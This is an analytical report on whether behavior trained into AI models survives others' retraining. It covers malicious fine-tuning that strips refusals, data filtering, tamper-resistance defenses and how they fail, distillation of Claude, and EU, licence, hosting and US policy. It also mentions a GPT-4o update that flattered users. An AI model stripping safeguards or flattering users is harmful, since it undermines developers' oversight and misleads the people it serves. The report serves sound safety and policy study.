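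The figure for values from pretraining text is the most uncertain, because OpenAI had less success than Tice and colleagues with the same documents. These values also did not consistently protect against later training on harmful data. A developer that puts neutrality into the pretraining text may protect that neutrality from the hospital's fine-tuning without making it much harder for the campaign group to remove.

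These differences matter little as long as retraining is rare. With $U$ at 0.5 and $m$ at 0.2, the remaining influence is 0.40 if retraining always destroys the choice and 0.50 if it never does. With $m$ at 0.6, the range widens to 0.20 to 0.50.

### How cheaper training affects each input

Lower costs raise $m$ and make $U$ fall sooner, but users can also spend the savings on keeping a choice. Suppose $m$ triples to 0.6, but $r$ also rises from 0.5 to 0.75 because enough hospitals test for neutrality and restore it. The remaining influence would be 0.425, close to the original 0.45.

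Inheritance has the largest effect. Each student or successor adds $V \times h$ to the total, where $V$ is its use relative to the original model's peak and $h$ is the share of the choice that it shows. Another company's student with a $V$ of 0.2 and an $h$ of 0.05 adds 0.01. The original developer's next model, trained under the same rule and with a $V$ of 0.5 and an $h$ of 0.9, adds 0.45, which doubles the starting case to 0.90. The total can exceed 1 if the successor is more popular than the original was.

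The developer has to post-train each new model anyway, so repeating the choice costs little extra. If it drops the rule instead, $h$ may be close to zero.

A developer could repeat a behavioral choice in every model for many years, but the choice's influence would still depend on the developer's market share, which can fall. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) tracked the models that scientists use. Among papers that used only one model family, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9 percent in 2023 to 44.2 percent in 2026. Llama's share fell from 12.0 to 8.6 percent in one year, while Qwen's reached 22.0 percent.

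### Published forecasts of AI progress

According to *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), few studies offer quantitative models of how AI spreads. Forecasts of automated AI research are more common. They are relevant to $U$ because faster research could make models obsolete sooner, and to $m$ because AI agents that can do research can also retrain models for people who lack the skills.

The strongest evidence for a faster pace comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimated speedup ranged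 from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

Some people expect much more, including Patel (2026), who predicts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI systems will be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel argues that AI research, like the mathematics AI has recently mastered, contains many well-defined problems that reward persistence and wide knowledge.

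In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To meet the definition, AI must outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, expect it in 2047.

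The panel may be too cautious about the near term. Its median forecasts for the longest software tasks AI would complete reliably by the end of 2026 were 3 to 4 hours, but a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

The two camps disagree less than their dates suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil gave about 20 percent. Even Erdil's figure is high enough that a forecast of model lifespans beyond 2028 deserves little confidence.

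If AI-assisted research doubled the pace at which models replace each other, the best guess of 18 months would fall to nine. METR's result alone doesn't justify halving the estimate, because faster improvement on well-defined tasks needn't mean that users switch twice as often. The hospital's testing may take just as long, although AI agents could do some of it and make switching easier.

Forecasts also differ on whether open or closed models will handle most use. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If the gap stays that small, more companies may build on open models, which would raise $m$. In the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026), the analyst Dylan Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI to outbid everyone else for computing power. More use would then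 run on closed models, which would lower $m$.

### Predictions that data could test

The probabilities below are rough judgments. The fourth and fifth apply only if someone runs the experiment.

| Prediction | Probability | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| In July 2027, at least five of the ten most downloaded text models on the Hub are more than a year old | 65% | The Hub's download counts and release dates |
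| Scientists' heavy use of 2024 models lasts longer than the 1.6 years that the full trend implies | 65% | Trišović's method with papers through 2027 |
| In December 2027, safety-removed models and their copies are less than 15% of new Qwen derivatives | 80% | A repeat of the 10a Labs search, with a matching count of all Qwen derivatives |
| By the end of 2027, SFT on 1,000 partisan examples makes an open chat model with at least 100 billion weights take the chosen side on most political questions | 85% | The same political questions before and after training |
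| By the end of 2027, fine-tuning such a model on medical notes preserves at least 80% of its two-sided political answers | 75% | The same test, with no political examples in the training data |

*Beyond the Binary* reports that five of the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025 were less than a year old, which provides a baseline for the first prediction. If eight or more are that new in 2027, models are probably being replaced faster, and the 13-month estimate becomes more plausible than the 18-month one. Download counts favor small models, so Lambert and Brand's adoption measure, which accounts for a model's size and age, would be a useful second check.

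The third prediction tests whether cheap tools are making deliberate removal normal. The current share is roughly 5 to 8 percent, so anything above 15 percent would mean it had about doubled. The last two predictions directly test $r$ for political neutrality. If medical fine-tuning removed half of a large model's two-sided answers, the hospital would threaten the developer's choice much more than the campaign group would, because ordinary fine-tuning is far more common.

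An outside forecast could help too. FutureSearch (2026) asks whether an open-weight model will top a major leaderboard on at least a quarter of the days in 2027. A yes answer would be a reason to expect more retraining. In mid-2026 the best open model scored 51 on one such leaderboard, and the best closed model scored 60.

Researchers could get better data on $U$ by following groups of customers from each model's release and recording when they switch. Li and colleagues call for this kind of data because their records cover only three months. For $m$, hosting companies could report what share of their tokens comes from fine-tuned models and which original model each was built from. They already bill customers by model and token, so many of them probably have most of the records needed.

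## Release decisions when behavior can be changed cheaply

A developer that releases a model's weights should assume that someone will remove its safety training, because no defense tested by outside researchers has reliably prevented this. The developer can still measure how dangerous the altered model would be, leave dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data, or withhold the weights. These measures help most against dangerous capabilities. They do little to preserve a behavioral choice such as political neutrality, and there are good reasons not to want such a choice to be permanent.

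### Testing the worst case before release

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with strong reinforcement learning skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

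In one version, the researchers removed only the model's refusals, using a round of RL that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, along with laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

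OpenAI compared the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity, no version beat o3, and none of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

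The tests could have erred in either direction. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune rival open models in the same way, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. But their training sets were small and their software for running the model was simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have made the model more capable than they did.

The method has held up better than the result. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by about four months. A new open-weight model near the frontier would therefore be far more capable than o3, and its developer could not justify releasing it on the same grounds. The verdict on gpt-oss is also less certain than it was. Most of its failures at hacking were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Newer software for running agents might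 correct some of them, and anyone who downloaded the model in 2025 can try it. However, attackers now have stronger open models to start from and little reason to use this one.

If each release only has to be no worse than the models already available, every release can look harmless while the overall danger keeps rising. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend weighing a model's absolute risk too, and they warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

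Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. In March 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). That may be changing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, calls worst-case tests of this kind a necessary step.

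The framework also describes how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered wider access through its own service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is the company's own account, but the order makes sense for any developer because releasing the weights is the one step it can't undo.

A worst-case test of the neutral model would probably show that a few dollars of SFT on partisan answers can make it take sides. It is harder to estimate how much more harm that partisan copy would do than one the campaign group could make from Qwen or Llama. If the difference is small, the test result is not a reason to withhold the weights.

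### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Fine-tuning can quickly restore an ability that a model has been trained not to show, but more fine-tuning is needed if the model never acquired the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove biology text that could help someone build a weapon.

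Their filter sends any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms to a small classifier, which judges whether the text is really about the unwanted subject. Filtering takes less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model. In the pretraining stage, the team went further and dropped every document that the word list flagged, about 8 percent of the total. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about dangerous biology, but about as well on general tests.

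When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge, the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with post-training defenses could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the post-training defenses but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on unrelated text is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

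The protection looks much weaker when measured in dollars. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one full fine-tuning run of the kind O'Brien and colleagues used costs about $50. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues also removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Restoring the lost ability cost $47 to $79 for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights, and much less for the smaller ones.

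The attacker may lack data. O'Brien and colleagues took their biology texts and test questions from a larger collection that also covers chemistry and cybersecurity. The whole collection cost its makers more than $200,000, and genuinely hazardous material should be harder to gather, though how much harder is unknown. Maiwald and colleagues already had the removed protein sequences, so their $79 is the cost for someone who already has the data.

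Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But no combination of defenses they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

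A developer can go beyond filtering by training the model to be bad at the unwanted subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting that text.

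They measured how many tokens of medical papers it took for each model to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows the results for their smallest and largest models.

| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million weights | Tokens needed, about 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 170,000 | 150,000 |
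| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

The advantage over filtering grew from 3 times to 20 times as the models got larger, which is encouraging. But the absolute amount of training is still tiny. Training on 2.09 million tokens costs less than a dollar, even at the price Thinking Machines charges for a model eight times the size. Nobody knows yet whether the advantage keeps growing up to the size of a frontier model.

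Filtering out only part of the data on a subject may not weaken a model's ability in it. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology text in several of gpt-oss's pretraining datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced, and found no sign that the filtering had weakened gpt-oss's ability in biology.

Data filtering doesn't transfer easily to political neutrality. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, and neutrality is a propensity. A developer that deleted partisan text would also delete the arguments its model needs to explain both sides. Adding text that shows the desired behavior may work better, though experiments have had mixed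 results.

### Training that resists later change

Other researchers have tried to build resistance into the safety training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen such defenses and sorts them by aim. Some are meant to stop harmful fine-tuning from having any effect. Others are meant to let it work but ruin the model's general abilities in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

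Several of the defenses have the developer rehearse the attack during training, using an objective of this form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_h)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the model safe and useful. $\theta'$ is the weights after a short simulated attack with harmful data $\mathcal{D}_h$. The penalty $R$ is high if the attack succeeds, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. To protect neutrality, a developer could simulate a few steps of training on partisan pamphlets, then adjust the weights so that those steps have little effect.

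This defense is weak because the developer has to choose the length of the rehearsal before release, and the campaign group can train for longer. Zloczower and colleagues tested this by applying six defenses to each of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples each time, for a total of 72 runs.

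In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average increase was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's score. However, one defense, VAA, kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in some other runs the attack succeeded only by damaging the model's abilities.

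An attacker can also try different methods instead of training for longer. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B with added defenses, using 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. It counted only attacks that reduced a model's score on a general knowledge test by 10 percent or less. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, which raised its harmfulness above 0.74 on the same kind of scale.

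Inventors of defenses against fine-tuning often report that their methods withstand training on thousands of examples or more. In tests by other researchers, however, the best defenses have lasted only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. More durable methods tend to harm the model's knowledge or fluency. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make removing them burdensome.

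These tests measured whether models complied with harmful requests, not whether they stayed politically neutral. A defense meant to preserve neutrality would also have to distinguish unwanted political training from legitimate political training. A self-destructing model might stop working when a newspaper fine-tunes it on the paper's editorials. The hospital could have the same problem if the defense misclassified some of its notes as an attack.

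### Keeping the weights closed

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can correct mistakes after release. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

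Keeping a model's weights closed doesn't stop others from copying what it can do. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of secretly training their models on Claude's answers. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports a total of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
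| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, use of computers, vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for RL, rewriting politically sensitive answers |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts, one of which had more than 20,000 at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that this kind of copying can nearly keep pace with new releases.

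The accusation rests on Anthropic's own investigation. The company says it identified the three companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from industry partners, but its post does not include the underlying records. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article, quotes no response from the three companies. It reports that critics online pointed to Anthropic's own use of other people's work. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

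In response, Anthropic built classifiers to detect the repetitive, narrowly focused requests typical of distillation. It tightened checks on new accounts and began sharing signs of distillation with other AI companies. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for ordinary customers. The post includes no figures on how well these measures work.

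Anthropic also argues that models made this way are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, but it reports no tests of those models. The argument is plausible for refusals, because R1's political avoidance barely carried over to the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Claude would also rarely refuse requests about coding and tool use, and a company could delete any refusals it did collect.

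Other choices might survive. A few dozen of Claude's balanced political answers in a general chat dataset could be enough to pass on some of its neutrality, as with R1's stock answers about Taiwan. Its tone could pass on even more easily. Hidden transfer through unrelated data is less likely, since these companies mostly build on their own base models. What the copies inherit from Claude therefore depends largely on which questions the companies asked, and their safety also depends on the safety training each company adds.

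According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to teach its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. If that is right, Claude supplied training data for the opposite of the even-handedness Anthropic wants from it. DeepSeek could not change Claude itself because the weights are closed, but it could still use Claude's outputs to train another model.

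Keeping the neutral model's weights private would protect the developer's own copies but do little to stop the campaign group from getting a partisan model. The group would use another company's open model instead, or ask the closed model for partisan speeches and train another model on them.

### Whether choices should be hard to change

Much of the value of open weights comes from other people's freedom to change them. Tse and colleagues point to users who adapt models to languages that large developers neglect, organizations that need to keep sensitive data on their own machines, and security teams that modify a model to defend their networks. Researchers can also check a developer's claims for themselves. Existing defenses are far from precise enough to block only harmful changes and leave all these uses alone.

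Another question is whose choices would become permanent. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who improve alignment methods are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors, because techniques that suppress bomb-making instructions can also suppress criticism of a government. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. They also discuss private owners, citing Elon Musk's changes to the political answers of the chatbot Grok.

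Their argument covers alignment methods in general, but it is strongest for durable ones. Perplexity could remove the political avoidance that DeepSeek trained into R1 because that training was easy to undo. If DeepSeek had used an effective tamper-resistant method, Perplexity's version, R1 1776, would have been much harder to produce. People who want such methods to make Western developers' safeguards last would be giving the same methods to every other developer.

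Filtering training data is less useful to censors when the missing facts are easy to find elsewhere. Ball and Hackemann describe filtering as the deepest form of control, since a model can't repeat what it never learned unless someone supplies the information later. But accounts of the Tiananmen Square massacre are freely available outside China, so anyone there could fine-tune the facts back in or put them in the prompt. Data for building a biological weapon is much harder to find, so filtering should work better against would-be attackers than against people restoring public facts. People who can only use a censored service would still be limited by the filtering.

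Ball and Hackemann also describe a libertarian view, which they don't share, that developers should not decide what adults may read or write. It holds that nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for extremism, and that ways around a model's restrictions are a safeguard for people under repressive governments. Ball and Hackemann reply that models without safeguards have already contributed to suicides and make crime easier, and that the stakes rise as AI acts with less supervision. They want alignment research to continue, alongside better tests for censorship and enough competing models that no single developer's choices dominate.

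The libertarian view is weakest for biological weapons, where one person misusing an altered copy could kill people who never agreed to the risk. It is much stronger for political neutrality, because a party's speechwriter has a legitimate use for a model that argues one side, and readers can compare its output with other sources. Partisan copies can still do harm, especially if their makers present them as neutral, but that is mainly a problem of disclosure, and locking the weights would also block legitimate uses.

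A developer that wants neutrality to last could instead make it easy to keep by publishing its political test questions and a set of neutral training examples with the weights, and by leaving the original model available as a teacher for repairs. The campaign group would ignore these, but the hospital could find out for tens of dollars whether its fine-tuning had made the model partisan, and could then use the examples and the original model to try to fix it.

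## Law, licences and hosting: where governments still have leverage

A government can make a developer train its model to behave a certain way, but it can't make that behavior last in copies that other people retrain. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the rule. Suppose a law required every chat model to be politically neutral at release, and a fifth of use was of retrained copies. The other four fifths would still be of neutral models, which might be good enough. If the law were meant to keep models from helping with biological weapons, a single retrained copy could defeat its purpose.

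Governments have more leverage over companies that run models for other people, because an inspector can test the version that customers use. They have some leverage over websites that host models, and very little over a person who retrains a downloaded copy in private.

### The EU's one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they do so only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the computing used to train the original as an indicator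 of such a change.

Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token. For a model with 8 billion weights, the campaign group's fine-tune on 15 million tokens therefore takes

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{7}) \approx 7 \times 10^{17}$$

operations. If the developer trained the original on 15 trillion tokens, that took about $7 \times 10^{23}$. A third of this is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$, so the fine-tune is roughly 330,000 times below the threshold. To reach it, the group would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, which would cost about 2.2 million dollars at the price that made its actual job cost 6.60.

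If the group can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, a fixed threshold applies. For most general-purpose models, it is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, still about 46,000 times as many as the fine-tune used. For models with systemic risk, a category that covers the most advanced ones, it is a third of $10^{25}$.

The Commission chose a relative threshold so that modifiers of small and large models face the same rule. The amount of computing used to modify a model is a reasonable indicator of new capabilities, because adding them tends to take a lot of data. But ten examples can be enough to change how a model answers, so the amount of computing is a poor indicator of changed behavior.

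The guidelines leave some doubt about how they treat low-compute changes to very capable models. Removing the refusals from a model with systemic risk takes little computing but could make it much more dangerous. The one-third test is only indicative, so the European Commission could argue that whoever did this had become a provider. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed the one-third threshold.

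If small modifications don't create a new provider, only the original developer has duties. The Commission set the threshold partly because a developer can't foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that developers should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of refusals. That reading would give the developer of an advanced open-weight model a legal reason to run worst-case fine-tuning tests before release, which may be the most useful thing the Act does about retraining.

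Even a modifier who crossed the threshold would not have to preserve the original model's behavior. The modifier would have to document the modification, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the new training data, and these duties would cover only the modification. If the modifier released the result under a free and open-source license, the documentation duty would not apply unless the model had systemic risk.

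These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's FAQ still gave the one-third threshold in April 2026. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach it and may change its approach as people use more computing power to modify models. A threshold low enough to cover the campaign group would also cover the hospital and nearly everyone else who fine-tunes a model.

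### What licenses require of derivatives

Developers can also use a license to set conditions for derivatives. Google's license for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it prohibits some uses, such as sexual chatbots. Permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 have no such restrictions on use, and they account for most of the licenses that uploaders report on Hugging Face.

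License terms often disappear as models pass from one person to the next. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the child had a different license in 15 percent of them. The changes ran mostly from restrictive licenses to permissive ones. Gemma's license most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, and some models had licenses that allow commercial use even though their parents' licenses prohibited it.

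Some of these changes probably breach the original terms, but others may be harmless, since an uploader can get separate permission or fill in the wrong label by mistake. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Whatever the reason, a hospital that downloads a relabeled model may see only an MIT license and never learn that the original developer had set conditions.

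A developer could require political neutrality in its licence. The clause might influence a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but would do little to deter an anonymous uploader. The developer could also lose its open-source exemption under the AI Act, because the Commission accepts restrictions on use only if they are proportionate and address significant risks to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on writing speeches for a political party would probably fail that test.

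### Hugging Face's content policy

The Commission treats the person who uploads a model as its provider, not the website that hosts it. What stays on Hugging Face therefore depends largely on the company's rules. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. The policy doesn't clearly cover these models, because one whose refusals have been removed wasn't necessarily designed for hacking.

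Hugging Face has enforced the policy unevenly. In early October it removed a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber use. Another version without safeguards, from the same uploader, stayed up, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A GLM-5.3 derivative from another account also stayed up, and its makers say they tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only one. The company had faced similar criticism in July over models that generate non-consensual deepfakes, according to Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

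People disagree about whether a host should remove such models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for stripping out refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the result is just a model that answers questions. Alan Woodward, a security researcher, accepts that determined criminals could strip out refusals themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering the finished model to everyone. According to upload records, people uploaded many more modified models after an automated tool made the work easier, which is consistent with Woodward's point. Removing a model leaves the repackaged copies in circulation but makes the model harder to find.

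A host could also test models and publish the results, which would help users without banning anything. The 2,875 popular models that Longpre and colleagues studied account for about half of all downloads from the site. Testing them all once for political slant, at 50 dollars each, would cost about 144,000 dollars, and less if the host skipped the many that don't generate text. The hospital could then check whether a derivative was still neutral before building on it.

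Hugging Face may soon have more money for such work, because Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), who runs Nvidia, promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site would remain open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. He also said that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation on the site, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026).

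Nvidia calls itself the site's largest contributor of open models, so it would apply the rules to its competitors' models as well as its own. The purchase would also give the US government a single large company to pressure. That pressure could help get dangerous models removed, but a government could also use it against models whose politics it dislikes.

### US federal testing and open-weight models

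A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary government review of powerful models before release. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

The White House framework for this review exempts open-weight models, according to two August reports (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*; Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. The White House had not published the framework in September, so outsiders could not check the wording (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

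The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. Nobody can recall open weights, so a review before release matters more for them than for closed models. The best argument for the exemption is that extra steps for American open models could push users toward Chinese competitors, which an American review would not cover either. Congress shares this concern. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

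Federal agencies examine some open-weight models after release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology called a model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks so far, according to a November 2026 report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The chairmen add that anyone could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The agency's assessment can warn users, but it came too late to influence the release.

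No federal policy requires developers to build in safeguards, according to SUN MEDIA's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. It describes a start-up called Abliteration that removed the refusals from GLM-5.3 and markets the result for offensive hacking and security testing. The company says its models still won't produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm. Those limits are its own behavioral choices, and they would be as hard to preserve in customers' hands as any other developer's.

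### Limits on what the government buys

The House chairmen's report focuses on American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report recommends barring those models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. It also proposes a standard for where models come from and an AI bill of materials, which would list the components of an AI product.

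Airbnb, one of the House report's examples, runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog summary of the report. Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, so the US government can't influence this use by restricting payments to Alibaba. It would have to act through Airbnb or its customers.

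The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress spent $5 billion to remove. They are right that a renamed model is harder to find than a radio on a cell tower. But they estimate that replacing a model can take months, and many companies will replace theirs anyway when a better one appears.

They also write that each derivative carries the original model's training and behavior. That is only partly true, since R1 1776 is derived from R1 but lost its political avoidance. A ban based on origin would exclude R1 1776 but could admit an American model trained on a few dozen of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. If the government is concerned about political slant, it should test the version it's buying.

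A model's origin matters more for behavior that tests might not detect. According to the report, Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. No test can prove that a model has no hidden behavior. This risk is a good reason to restrict the origin of models that run a power grid, but a weaker reason to restrict the origin of an assistant that rebooks vacation rentals.

### Tests of a model's ancestry

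A bill of materials is only as good as the suppliers' honesty unless someone can check it. If both models' weights are available, a tester can compare them directly. In Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, the comparison uses the attention matrices, which help determine how a model relates the tokens in a text to one another. For each layer, the researchers calculated how widely the numbers in a matrix vary, then correlated the results for two models:

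$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\left((\sigma^{A}_{1},\dots,\sigma^{A}_{L}),\,(\sigma^{B}_{1},\dots,\sigma^{B}_{L})\right)$$

Here $\sigma^{A}_{l}$ is the standard deviation of the weights in layer $l$ of model $A$, and $L$ is the number of layers. Fine-tuning barely changes the pattern of standard deviations across layers, so a derivative's pattern should correlate strongly with its parent's.

Yoon and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for most other pairs. They concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's, which Huawei has denied. Some pairs within the Qwen family also reached about 0.9, so a high correlation might reflect similar training methods rather than one model being built from the other. They also compared only about a dozen models and gave no rate of false matches, so their result is a reason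 to investigate but not enough to justify a fine.

A tester without the weights can compare the models' answers instead. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 100,000 unfinished sentences to a model of unknown origin and to a set of possible ancestors. They measured how closely each candidate's continuations matched the unknown model's. If the closest candidate matched better than chance could explain, they recorded it as an ancestor and repeated the test on the rest. They stopped when no remaining candidate passed.

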